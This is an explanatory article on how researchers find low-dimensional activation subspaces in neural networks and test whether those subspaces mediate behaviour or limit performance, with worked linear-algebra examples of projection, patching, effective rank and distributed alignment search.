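# Low-dimensional activation subspaces as causal bottlenecks in neural networks: how they are found and whether they limit performance

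## Activations, subspaces and interventions

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, its activations, and computes its output from them. Researchers can change some of a network's behaviours by altering its activations along only a few directions. These directions span a low-dimensional subspace. If an input's effect on the output passes through that subspace, the subspace mediates the behaviour. A stronger claim is that the subspace is a bottleneck, meaning that the network performs worse than it would if the subspace had more dimensions.

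A network can rely on a subspace to perform a task without that subspace limiting how well it performs. Ablating the subspace tests whether the network depends on it. Testing whether it limits performance requires increasing its capacity and measuring whether performance improves.

Research on such subspaces is part of mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning in which researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. The basic tools come from linear algebra and can be illustrated in three dimensions.

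### Activations in transformers and state-space models

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer and one position for a given input. In a language model, each position corresponds to a token, which is a word or word fragment in the text. A vector of d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space, so one can speak of directions in that space. For Llama-3-8B, an openly available language model from Meta, d is 4,096.

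A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, keeps one such vector, called the residual stream, at every position and updates it layer by layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. A layer writes by computing a new vector from the stream and adding it, so what earlier layers wrote stays unless a later layer cancels it. At the first layer, the stream holds little beyond the identity of the current token. After the last layer, a fixed unembedding matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the model's prediction of the next token.

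Each layer contains a feed-forward block (or MLP), which works on every position separately, and an attention block, which moves information between positions. An attention block has several heads. Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot products of the current position's query with the keys of the current and all earlier positions, turns the results into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. A last matrix maps this average back into the residual stream. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design, in which the heads divide the width of the model among themselves. With 32 heads in a 4,096-wide model, each head can write in at most 128 independent directions.

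As a transformer generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a memory store called the KV cache, which grows with every token.

A state-space model keeps no such record. It carries a recurrent state, a block of numbers of fixed size, from each token to the next. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, give the update for one channel (one entry of the layer's input vector) in this form:

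s_t = A s_(t−1) + B x_t,  y_t = C s_t

Here x_t is the channel's input at token t, s_t is a state of N numbers, and y_t is the output. A determines how much of the old state survives, B how the new input enters, and C how the layer reads the state out. With D channels, the layer stores D × N numbers however many tokens it has processed. Mamba introduced a version in which B, C and a time-step parameter depend on the current token. The time-step parameter sets how strongly that token overwrites the state. These changes let the model retain information from some tokens while information from others fades.

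A state of fixed size can still be large. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) calculates that one layer of the successor model Mamba-2 stores as many numbers as an attention layer of the same width caches for 128 tokens. *A Self-Pruning Transformer* (2026) lists 20 MB of stored state for a Mamba model at any context length, against 4 KB per token for a Llama 3 model whose cache has been reduced tenfold. At those sizes, the transformer has more memory than the Mamba model only after about 5,000 tokens. Gu and Dao write that a recurrent model's effectiveness is limited by how well its state compresses the context. This limit holds in principle, but whether a particular trained model reaches it, and in which layer, remains an open question.

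### Subspaces and projection

A direction in activation space is a vector whose length doesn't matter, so by convention it is scaled to length one. A subspace contains every point that can be reached by adding multiples of some chosen directions. Its dimension is the largest number of those directions that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two independent directions give a plane. The complement of a subspace contains every vector at right angles to it, so a 70-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional residual stream has a 4,026-dimensional complement.

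Projection divides an activation between a subspace and its complement. Take the direction v = (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), which has length one, and the activation h = (3, 0, 3). Their dot product, 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, measures how far h extends along v. The projection of h onto the line through v, written Ph, is therefore three times v:

Ph = 3 × (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) = (1, 2, 2)

The remainder, h − Ph = (2, −2, 1), lies in the complement because its dot product with v is 2/3 − 4/3 + 2/3 = 0. The two parts add up to h, so the split loses no information.

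To project onto a subspace of more than one dimension, we choose perpendicular unit vectors that span it, project onto each one and add the results. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix V, then P = VVᵀ. Many choices of V give the same P, because P depends only on the subspace.

The direction v mixes all three coordinates, as is normal in trained networks, where a single coordinate (a neuron) seldom corresponds to one thing. Many intervention methods therefore assume that the units of representation are subspaces rather than neurons, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) observe in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*.

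### Rank and effective rank

The rank of a matrix or a set of activations is the number of independent directions it spans. To find the rank of a set of activations, one stacks the vectors from many inputs as the rows of a matrix and computes its singular values. Each singular value measures how strongly the data extend along one of several perpendicular directions, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

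For real activations this count tells one very little, because noise lifts nearly every singular value slightly above zero. Effective rank is a graded alternative, which Roy and Vetterli proposed in 2007 and which Wang and colleagues use. One divides each singular value by the sum of them all, which gives shares p_1, p_2 and so on, and computes

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

The exponent is the entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly they are spread. If k singular values are equal and the others are zero, the effective rank is k. In general, it lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, as *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) notes.

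The name covers more than one formula. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) uses the entropy over eigenvalues, which for centred activations is equivalent to squaring the singular values first. *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers* (2026) counts the directions needed to reach a set share of the variance. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) uses the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The choice matters, as an example with singular values of 8, 1 and 1 shows.

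| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Rank | 3 |
| Effective rank, entropy of singular values | 1.9 |
| Effective rank, entropy of squared singular values | 1.2 |
| Stable rank | 1.03 |
| Directions needed for 95% of the variance | 1 |
| Directions needed for 99% of the variance | 3 |

Effective ranks from two papers are thus comparable only if both used the same recipe.

Wang and colleagues collected 10 million activation vectors each for the attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and residual stream in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The attention outputs, which are the vectors that attention blocks add to the residual stream, had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for the feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. Results were similar in other layers and model families. The team also removed the activations and restored them one singular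 direction at a time. Restoring 39.1% of the dimensions of the attention outputs recovered more than 99% of the lost predictive performance, while the same recovery for the residual stream took 96.9%.

The residual stream as a whole is not low-dimensional, but the part of it that matters for one task may be. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies subspaces in Llama-3-8B that have 68 to 73 dimensions, less than 2% of the stream. Low dimensionality, whether in the whole stream or in the part that matters for one task, does not show that the model would do better with more dimensions.

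### Ablation, patching and steering

Measurements like these describe activations but don't show whether the network uses a subspace. To find out, researchers must change the activations while the network runs and see how its output changes.

Ablation removes an activation, or the part of it that lies in a subspace. For the activation (3, 0, 3) and the direction v above, setting the part along v to zero leaves (2, −2, 1). Since a value of zero may never occur in practice, researchers often use the average over many inputs instead.

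Patching, also known as an interchange intervention, replaces an activation with its value from a run on another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. One runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores a component's activation, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component is important for recalling a landmark's location.

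Patching a subspace is the same operation with a smaller target. The input that supplies the new value is the source, and the input whose run one alters is the base:

h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

Let h_base be (3, 0, 3) as before and let h_source be (4, 5, 2). The difference between them is (1, 5, −1), and its dot product with v is 1/3 + 10/3 − 2/3 = 3. Its projection is therefore (1, 2, 2), and

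h_new = (3, 0, 3) + (1, 2, 2) = (4, 2, 5)

The new activation has a component of 6 along v, the same as the source, and its remainder is (2, −2, 1), the same as the base. The reverse intervention patches the complement and gives (3, 3, 0), which keeps the base's value along v and takes everything else from the source. Tang and colleagues run both versions. If the small subspace carries the behaviour, the first patch should produce the source's answer and the second should not.

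In this example v was given, but in a real network, finding it is much of the work. One method, distributed alignment search, learns the subspace by training it to make such patches succeed. Another difficulty is that the vector (4, 2, 5) belongs to neither input, and possibly no input would produce it. Grant and colleagues find that common interventions often move activations outside their natural range, which is harmless in some cases and harmful in others.

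Steering adds a vector to an activation, or scales part of it, at run time. It needs no source input and no retraining. Adding 6v to the base activation gives (5, 4, 7), whose component along v is 9, larger than for either input. The experimenter chooses the size of the change, which affects the result. Ablation depends only on the line through v, not on v's length. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a well-known study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues used one vector for both steering and ablation and reported both results as evidence for a single refusal direction. Both operations are legitimate, but they test slightly different claims.

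### Why a few directions might be enough

Researchers usually expect small subspaces to matter because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The idea goes back to word vectors, in which the step from "king" to "queen" roughly equals the step from "man" to "woman". Researchers have since found directions in large models for features such as sentiment and truthfulness, and steering along some of them changes the text accordingly. A model presumably has to represent far more features than it has dimensions, and the proposed explanation for how it does this is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks store more features than dimensions when each feature is rarely active, by using directions that are not quite at right angles. The features then interfere with each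 other. For example, if three directions share a plane at 120 degrees to each other, a feature of strength 1 along one of them registers as −0.5 on the other two. This does little harm as long as the features rarely occur together, but it also means that ablating one direction removes part of the features stored along the others.

The idea that networks represent features as directions is a working hypothesis with known exceptions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, which covers all features, from a weak form, which covers only some. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form. One type of recurrent network encodes a token's position in concentric layers, and transformers arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is hard to refute because it doesn't specify which features it covers,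 so its defenders can treat any counterexample as an exception. Results also depend on how the feature is defined. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished white pieces from black with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but distinguished "my" pieces from "your" pieces with 99% accuracy.

Subspace methods can still handle the circles. Lee and colleagues count them as exceptions to linearity, whereas Yao and colleagues consider a circle compatible with linearity because it lies in a plane, which is a two-dimensional subspace. The second view is the useful one for patching, because patching the whole plane can still transfer the day of the week even though no single direction holds it. Whether the subspace is a line or a plane, a network may represent a feature without using it. A linear classifier may read the feature from the activations with near-perfect accuracy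 even though later layers never use it, so Lee and colleagues ask that any claim about use be supported by an intervention.

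## What it means for a subspace to be a causal bottleneck

Researchers use "bottleneck" both for a subspace that an effect has to pass through and for one that limits performance. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) seem to mean the first when they list being a "causal bottleneck" among the properties for judging a part of a network in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, their survey of causal methods in interpretability. A subspace can be a bottleneck in the first sense without limiting performance, just as an island's only bridge doesn't slow traffic if ten cars cross it each day.

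The claim that a subspace is a causal bottleneck in the stronger sense breaks down into four premises:

1. Changing the subspace's content changes the behaviour.
2. No other route through the network can do the subspace's work.
3. The task needs more than the subspace can carry.
4. Widening the subspace, with all else equal, raises performance.

A subspace that satisfies premises 1 and 2 is a mediator, and one that satisfies all four is a limiting bottleneck. Mueller and colleagues use "mediator" more loosely, for anything on a causal path between input and output, so several mediators in their sense can each carry part of the input's effect on the output. Premise 2 rules this out because a bottleneck must carry the whole effect.

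### Evidence for each premise

To test premise 1, researchers patch or ablate the subspace and measure the indirect effect, which Mueller and colleagues define as

indirect effect = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, z is the content of the subspace, and m is a measure of the output, such as the probability of the right answer. When the network runs undisturbed, z takes the value z₁. The "do" means the experimenter sets z to another value, z₂, by ablation or patching. Patching from an input with a different right answer gives the strictest test, because the experimenter can predict which answer the network should switch to, not just that the output will change.

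*Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) offers an analogy for premise 2. Food affects a sailor's risk of scurvy through vitamin C. If we held the sailor's vitamin C fixed and the risk still varied with diet, food would also have to act by some other route. The equivalent test in a network is to hold the subspace at a fixed value, change the input and check whether the output still changes.

In an experiment in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), a recurrent agent usually took about 250 steps to converge on a solution to a navigation task. When the researchers gave it a memory state from a run that had already converged, it took about 50. It still took about 50 when they kept only the dimensions that a correlation analysis had ranked highest and randomised the rest. The top dimensions were therefore sufficient for the speedup. To show that they were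 also necessary, one must randomise them, leave the others intact and find that the speedup disappears.

Researchers often call these two tests sufficiency and necessity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, calls a circuit (a set of connected components) sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour while everything outside it runs on activations from a corrupted input, and necessary if ablating it degrades the behaviour. The two effects can differ considerably in size. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports both for filters in an image classifier. Amplifying the filters associated with a class switched predictions to that class 69.6 percentage points more often than amplifying random filters. Zeroing the top eight filters for a class disrupted correct classifications 34.7 points more often than zeroing random ones. With only three filters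 the gap was 11.2 points, so correct classifications did not depend on those three alone.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, stress that a successful patch doesn't establish necessity, since other components might have worked equally well. They also annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the experiments supported. A typical case is claiming to have found "the circuit for X" when the evidence supports only "a circuit for X".

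Patching and ablation don't test premise 3, because it compares what a subspace can carry with what the task requires. Testing it requires an estimate of both, for example the number of separate facts the model must hold for a prompt and the number the subspace can hold without mixing them up. If the premise is true, errors should increase once the task requires more than the subspace can carry, and they should involve the information that the subspace lacks.

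Testing premise 4 requires widening the subspace. Narrowing it is much easier but is not a substitute. In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) argues, for the output layer of language models, that harm from deleting directions the model uses does not show that extra directions would help. The condition "with all else equal" is also hard to meet. A network with a wider channel usually has more parameters and may be easier to train, so it could do better for reasons unrelated to how much the channel carries.

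Premise 4 does not follow from premise 3, because a channel can be too narrow to carry the whole signal and still be the right width for the data available. Ham, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections*, analyse a two-layer linear network that removes noise from data through a middle layer. Widening this layer lets the network represent more of the signal, which lowers the bias component of the test error. It also makes the learned map depend more on the noise in the particular training set, which raises the variance component. In their tests on small photographs, the best width depended on how the number of input dimensions compared with the number of training examples.

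### A linear example

Suppose the correct output for an input (x₁, x₂, x₃) is

y = (3x₁, 2x₂, x₃)

and the three inputs are independent with variance 1. The singular values of this map are 3, 2 and 1. The outputs have variances of 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 14. Now suppose that a network has to send everything it knows about the input through a channel of k numbers, with a linear encoder before the channel and a linear decoder after it.

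The whole network is then a linear map of rank at most k. *Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2023) states the standard result that the map with the smallest squared error keeps the k largest singular values and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1 the channel carries x₁, and the network misses 4 + 1 = 5 of the 14 units of variance, or 36%. With k = 2 it misses 1 unit, or 7%, and with k = 3 it misses none. Because the inputs vary equally in all directions, these figures hold for any map with the same singular values, even if its directions don't line up with the coordinates.

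In the network with k = 1, the channel holds 1 for the base input (1, 1, 1), and the output is (3, 0, 0). For the source input (2, 5, 5), the channel holds 2. Patching this value into the base run changes the output to (6, 0, 0), which is exactly what the network produces for the source. By the standards of a patching experiment, this is a complete success, but the correct output for the source is (6, 10, 5). The patch transferred everything the channel held but could not reveal the information that never entered it.

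If the correct output is instead (3x₁, 0, 0), the map from input to output has only one nonzero singular value. A channel of width 1 can then carry all the information needed to compute the output, so widening it does not improve performance.

| Singular values of the target | Channel width | Does patching the channel transfer the network's output? | Variance missed | Gain from one more dimension |
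|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | Yes | 36% | 29 points |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | Yes | 7% | 7 points |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | Yes | 0% | None |
| 3, 0, 0 | 1 | Yes | 0% | None |

The first and last rows describe the same network. Training on either task gives a width-1 network that outputs (3x₁, 0, 0), so no intervention on its activations could distinguish the two cases. Yet the channel limits the network on only one of the two tasks. A channel can therefore mediate a network's output without limiting its performance, and showing that it does limit performance requires looking at the task as well as the network.

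The example also shows when a bottleneck subspace is unique. *Optimal Linear Baseline Models for Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) studies the related problem of reconstructing an input through a map of limited rank. It proves that a best map which drops some of the signal is unique only if the last singular value kept is larger than the first one dropped. With singular values of 3, 2 and 2, a channel of width 2 would have to carry x₁, but its other dimension could carry x₂, x₃ or any mixture of them equally well. Two equally good networks might then have different bottleneck subspaces.

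### Narrow by design or by training

The architecture fixes the width in the linear example, as it does for the recurrent state of a Mamba model, the output of a single attention head, and the last layer of a language model, which is usually much narrower than the vocabulary (the "softmax bottleneck"). Such a limit holds for every setting of the weights. One can test whether it matters by training a wider version in the same way.

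Other subspaces are narrow because training made them so. The subspaces that Tang and colleagues studied in Llama-3-8B take up only a small part of the residual stream, and nothing in the architecture stops the model from using more of it for the same task. This is some reason to doubt that the narrowness hurts, since gradient descent could have used a few more directions if they would have lowered the training loss. It is only a presumption, because training can settle on a poor solution, and because the model stores other features in the other directions, so using more of them for one task may increase interference with the rest. One could test premise 4 here by changing the training objective or the data so that the model spreads the task over more directions, then checking whether it performs better.

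### Why scaling is not widening

Multiplying a channel by a constant is far easier than widening it because it needs no retraining, but it leaves the number of independent directions unchanged. If the channel holds only x₁, multiplying it by five gives 5x₁, which adds no information about x₂. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, gives the general rule, called the data processing inequality, that a representation cannot convey more about a target than the signal it was computed from.

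In the width-1 network above, doubling the channel's strength makes the output (6x₁, 0, 0). The error in the first coordinate now has variance 9. Adding the 5 units that the network already missed gives 14 out of 14, the same error as always outputting zero. If training had instead left the channel at half its proper strength, the network would output (1.5x₁, 0, 0) and miss 7.25/14, or 52%, of the variance. Doubling the channel's strength would then reduce the missed variance to 36%, but the channel would still have width 1, and no scaling factor could bring the missed variance below 36%.

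Scaling can also help when the channel is noisy. Suppose noise of variance 1 enters the width-1 channel after the encoder. With x₁ at its normal strength, the best decoder misses 68% of the output variance. If the encoder sends 5x₁ and the decoder adjusts to match, this falls to 38%. *Principal Bit Analysis* (2021) treats rounding in a linear autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it) as noise of fixed strength and finds that the best encoder then scales up its leading dimensions without limit. When someone steers a trained network at run time, however, the decoder does not adjust.

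Normalisation is another reason, because many networks rescale each activation vector to a standard length before passing it to the next layer. Amplifying one part of the vector therefore shrinks the rest, and the gain may come from weakening something harmful elsewhere. With saturation, a smaller constant can even work better. A sigmoid gate turns inputs of 10 and 12 into 0.99995 and 0.99999, a difference too small to have much effect on later layers. Dividing the inputs by ten first gives 0.73 and 0.77.

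A gain from scaling is therefore evidence that some activations had the wrong size, but only weak evidence for premise 4. This matters for *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which infers a performance-limiting bottleneck in Mamba largely from the benefit of multiplying activations by a constant. Changing the width can also change the scale by accident. When Murugan reduced the rank of a training signal, he rescaled the result to its original size to keep the two effects separate.

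### Hard cases

A network's output could be s × f(x), where s is the activation along one direction and equals 1 for the inputs the network answers and 0 for the few it doesn't. Setting s to zero removes every behaviour, so an ablation study would rank this direction above everything else in the network. But swapping s between two questions that the network answers changes nothing, because s is 1 for both. The direction carries one bit, whether to answer, and f(x) determines the content of the answer. Giving s a second dimension would not improve any answer, so the direction mediates the decision to answer but is not a limiting bottleneck.

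A network with a backup route is harder to classify. Suppose route B is idle while route A works, but takes over when A fails. Patching A changes the output, but ablating A may not. Mueller and colleagues note that attention heads sometimes compensate for each other in this way. On the definition above, A is not a bottleneck, because B can do the same job. Measuring the width of A alone would also be wrong. If each route is one dimension wide and both can run together, they form a channel of width 2, and the network in the linear example could get down to 7% instead of 36%.

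Skip connections carry activations past a layer unchanged, which gives information a second route through the network. Ham and colleagues study a version of their network in which the noisy input also goes straight to the output and the narrow layer only adds a correction. The ideal correction is the noise with its sign reversed, so the layer has to represent the noise instead of the signal. The residual stream of a transformer similarly runs past every layer, so a layer that writes in only a few directions does not force the rest of the computation through them.

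Finally, a channel can be wide but noisy. By Shannon's formula, one dimension with Gaussian noise carries at most ½ log₂(1 + S) bits per use, where S is the variance of the signal divided by that of the noise. Ten dimensions with S = 0.1 carry at most about 0.7 bits in total, while one dimension with S = 15 carries up to 2. The ten-dimensional channel may well limit performance, but noise is a better explanation than narrowness, even though adding dimensions would help as well as reducing the noise.

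Without noise, the opposite problem arises. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that in a deterministic network the mutual information between input and hidden activity (the number of bits that one gives about the other) is trivially infinite. A single number of unlimited precision could encode a whole book in its digits. Real networks compute with limited precision, and later layers can't read out arbitrary digits, so dimension is a useful stand-in for capacity. Premise 3 is properly a claim about capacity, which dimension only approximates.

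### Subspaces that only look like bottlenecks

High variance in a direction doesn't show that a network uses it, although researchers often begin with the directions in which activations vary most. In the earlier task, where the correct output is (3x₁, 0, 0), giving x₃ a variance of 100 makes it account for 98% of the input variance, but it still has no effect on the correct output. A probe (a simple classifier or regression fitted to the activations) could still recover x₃. Selecting directions by variance can also miss structure in the data. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) constructs data with one high-variance direction and a second, hidden direction. Principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions by variance, can find the first and recover nothing of the second.

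A direction that steers the network satisfies a weak form of premise 1, since adding to it changes the output. Tang and colleagues also require the subspace to carry information about the task from the prompt to the answer. Grant and colleagues construct a case that meets only the weak condition, which shows that a successful intervention need not reveal how the network normally works. In their example, two coordinates are equal for every natural input, and the next layer gives them opposite weights, so their contributions cancel. If the experimenter patches one of them from 1 to 3 and leaves the other at 1, the contributions no longer cancel and the output changes. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation of this kind is unlikely in practical models.

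### Other meanings of "bottleneck"

The word has an older technical meaning in machine learning. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, ask how to compress a signal X into a summary T that keeps what X tells us about some other variable Y. A transcript of speech is a good summary in this sense, because it takes up far less room than the sound wave and keeps all the words. They look for the T that minimises

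I(T; X) − β I(T; Y)

where I is mutual information and β sets how much relevant detail is worth. At β = 0 every input maps to the same point, and as β grows, the summary becomes more detailed. The width of this bottleneck is in bits, with no reference to directions in activation space. Narrowness is also the aim of the method, whereas in a limiting bottleneck it is the fault.

Tishby and others later proposed that deep networks learn such summaries by themselves. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recounts the history. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 that small networks first fit the data and then, over a longer phase, discard information about the input. A year later, Saxe and colleagues found no such phase in networks with the common ReLU activation function, but later work did find compression in ReLU networks when the inputs contained irrelevant information.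 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, according to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), which avoids the estimation problem by using networks with a finite set of activation values. The theory holds that compression helps a network generalise, so even if the theory is right, finding compression in a layer would not be evidence that the layer is too narrow.

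Concept bottleneck models are closer to the causal notion. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), a network first predicts concepts that experts have named, such as bone spurs in an X-ray or the colour of a bird's wing, and then makes its final prediction from these alone. The input can therefore affect the final prediction only through the concepts, as premise 2 requires. The paper contrasts this design with models whose final stage also receives the raw input, which makes it impossible to intervene on a concept in isolation.

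But closing the side channel doesn't control what passes through the concept layer. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) observe that training each component to predict its concept doesn't stop it from encoding other information, in the worst case the entire input. They add an information-bottleneck penalty on whatever a component encodes about the input beyond its concept. A layer this strict has its own risk, because a low-dimensional concept layer may lose information that the experts' concepts don't capture, as Margeloiu (2021) describes in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* This is premise 3 applied to a deliberately narrow layer. The loss need not be large, since the 2020 models performed about as well as standard networks on the tasks they were tested on, though the kind of leakage that Almudévar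 and colleagues describe may have helped them.

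## How candidate subspaces are found

Researchers have to find a subspace before they can test whether it mediates a network's behavior or limits its performance, except in models built with a known narrow layer, such as concept bottleneck models. The search methods differ mainly in what the researcher must supply. Some need only activations, others also need labels for the inputs, and distributed alignment search needs a hypothesis about how the network solves the task.

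### Statistical methods

Principal component analysis needs only activations. It subtracts the average activation across many inputs, then finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. The top k directions span the candidate subspace. The method assumes that whatever matters for the behaviour also varies a lot across the chosen inputs. If every prompt asks for a translation into French, a direction that encodes the target language has the same value throughout, so subtracting the average removes it. After this subtraction, n activations can yield at most n − 1 directions.

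With labelled inputs, one can subtract the average activation for one class from the average for another. Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction this way, by comparing harmful with harmless instructions. With c classes, the differences span at most c − 1 dimensions. This method finds nothing if the classes have the same average activation and differ only in how their activations spread around it. It also picks up any other differences between the classes. If the harmful instructions happen to be longer, the direction partly encodes length.

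A linear probe uses the same labels but fits a classifier or a regression to the activations, and its weight vector gives the direction. To find more directions, one can remove that direction from the activations and train another probe. Probing works only if a weighted sum of the coordinates can recover the label. With fewer examples than dimensions, a probe can usually fit even random labels, so only its accuracy on new inputs is informative. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) classes probing among the observational methods, which may not reflect the causes of a network's behaviour.

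The singular value decomposition of a cross-covariance matrix suits cases with several numerical targets. Let the rows of H be n activations and the rows of Y the corresponding targets, both with their averages subtracted. The matrix

C = HᵀY / n

contains the covariance of every activation coordinate with every target. Its left singular vectors are directions in activation space, ordered by how strongly they covary with some combination of the targets. If the targets are the latitude and longitude of a city and the activations have 4,096 coordinates, C is a 4,096 × 2 matrix and yields at most two directions. Unlike principal component analysis, this method ignores variation that has nothing to do with the targets. But the ranking depends on the targets' units, and the method misses relationships with no linear part. For example, a target equal to the square of an activation that varies symmetrically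 around zero has no covariance with it.

These methods can disagree even in two dimensions. Suppose a network encodes a label y, which is −1 or 1 with equal probability, in the activation

h = (y + n, n)

where n is unrelated variation with variance 9. The first principal component is about (0.73, 0.69) and accounts for 97% of the variance, nearly all of which comes from n. The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference points along (1, 0), and so does the cross-covariance with y. A least-squares probe multiplies this cross-covariance by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, which gives (1, −1), the one direction in which n cancels.

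Suppose the next layer computes h₁ − h₂, which equals y. The base input has y = −1 and n = 2, so h = (1, 2). The source input has y = 1 and n = −1, so h = (0, −1). A successful patch should change the next layer's result from −1 to 1.

| Method | Direction | Result after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component | (0.73, 0.69) | −1.1 |
| Difference of means, cross-covariance | (1, 0) | −2 |
| Least-squares probe | (0.71, −0.71) | 1 |

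Here only the probe finds the direction the network uses. If the next layer instead used only h₁, patching along (1, 0), but not along the probe's direction, would transfer that layer's result exactly. The activations are the same in both cases, so no statistic computed from them and the labels could identify the direction the network uses.

### Low-dimensional attention outputs

How low-dimensional a set of activations looks depends on what it is compared with and how dimension is measured. The attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B have an effective rank of about 60%, which is low compared with that of the residual stream. But 60% of 4,096 dimensions is about 2,460, more than thirty times as many as in the subspaces that Tang and colleagues studied. Wang and colleagues also counted the singular values larger than 1% of the largest one, which made up 74.7% of the total in the attention outputs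 and 100% in the residual stream.

To trace where the low rank comes from, the team split the variance of the attention outputs into two factors. Let Z be the outputs of all the heads side by side and W the matrix that maps them into the residual stream. For a direction e of length one, let v = We. Then

variance along e = (variance of Z along v) × (length of v)²

The first factor depends on how much the heads' outputs vary, and the second on how much W stretches or shrinks that variation. Wang and colleagues found that W compresses the outputs further. In the ICML 2026 version of the paper, they attribute the low rank to overlap among the directions that different heads write in. The heads could fill all 4,096 dimensions only if no two of them shared any.

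The team's restoration experiment also shows that variance is a poor guide to causal importance. About 1,600 dimensions of the attention outputs were enough to recover nearly all the lost performance, which means that many of the directions that raise the effective rank contribute little to performance. The residual stream needed almost all of its dimensions, so even directions with very low variance matter there. Both results are averages over general text, so leaving out a direction that the model needs only for a rare task might hardly change them.

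Knowing where the variance lies can still help other methods find candidate subspaces. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Many features are often "dead", which Wang and colleagues define as never active in 10 million tokens. When they initialised the features in the high-variance subspace of the attention outputs and used an optimiser suited to sparse updates, the share of dead features in a dictionary of one million fell from 87% to below 1%.

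### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which selects a subspace by the effects of patching it. The researcher begins with a high-level causal model, a small program with named intermediate variables that might describe how the network solves the task. DAS then trains a subspace so that patching it has the same effect on the network as changing one of these variables has on the program.

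One of their examples is a network that computes the logical "and" of two inputs. The program stores the first input as V₁ and the second as V₂, and outputs "true" if both are true. If the program runs on (false, true) with V₁ swapped for its value from a run on (true, true), the output changes from "false" to "true".

The network receives x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and has two neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

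h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

It outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. The base (0, 1) has the activation (−0.34, 0.94), and the source (1, 1) has the activation (0.60, 1.28).

Suppose first that V₁ corresponds to the first neuron. Replacing h₁ in the base with its value from the source gives (0.60, 0.94). The sum is 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". The program outputs "true", so the first neuron does not correspond to V₁.

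The weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so rotating the activations back recovers it. In the rotated coordinates, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1). Rotating this forward by 20 degrees gives activations of (0.60, 1.28), whose sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true" as predicted. So V₁ has a one-dimensional subspace, the line through (0.94, 0.34), but neither neuron is aligned with it.

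In a real network nobody knows the rotation in advance. DAS learns it as an orthogonal matrix R, which may include reflections as well as rotations. For a variable with k dimensions, the swap is

h_new = Rᵀ [first k coordinates of R h_source, remaining coordinates of R h_base]

This is the ordinary subspace patch, with the first k rows of R as the directions that span the subspace. For each pair of base and source, one computes the program's answer after the matching swap and uses it as the label. The loss is

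L(R) = Σ CE(network's output after the swap, program's output after the swap)

where the sum runs over the training pairs and CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives high probability to the program's answer. Gradient descent adjusts R and leaves the network's own weights alone.

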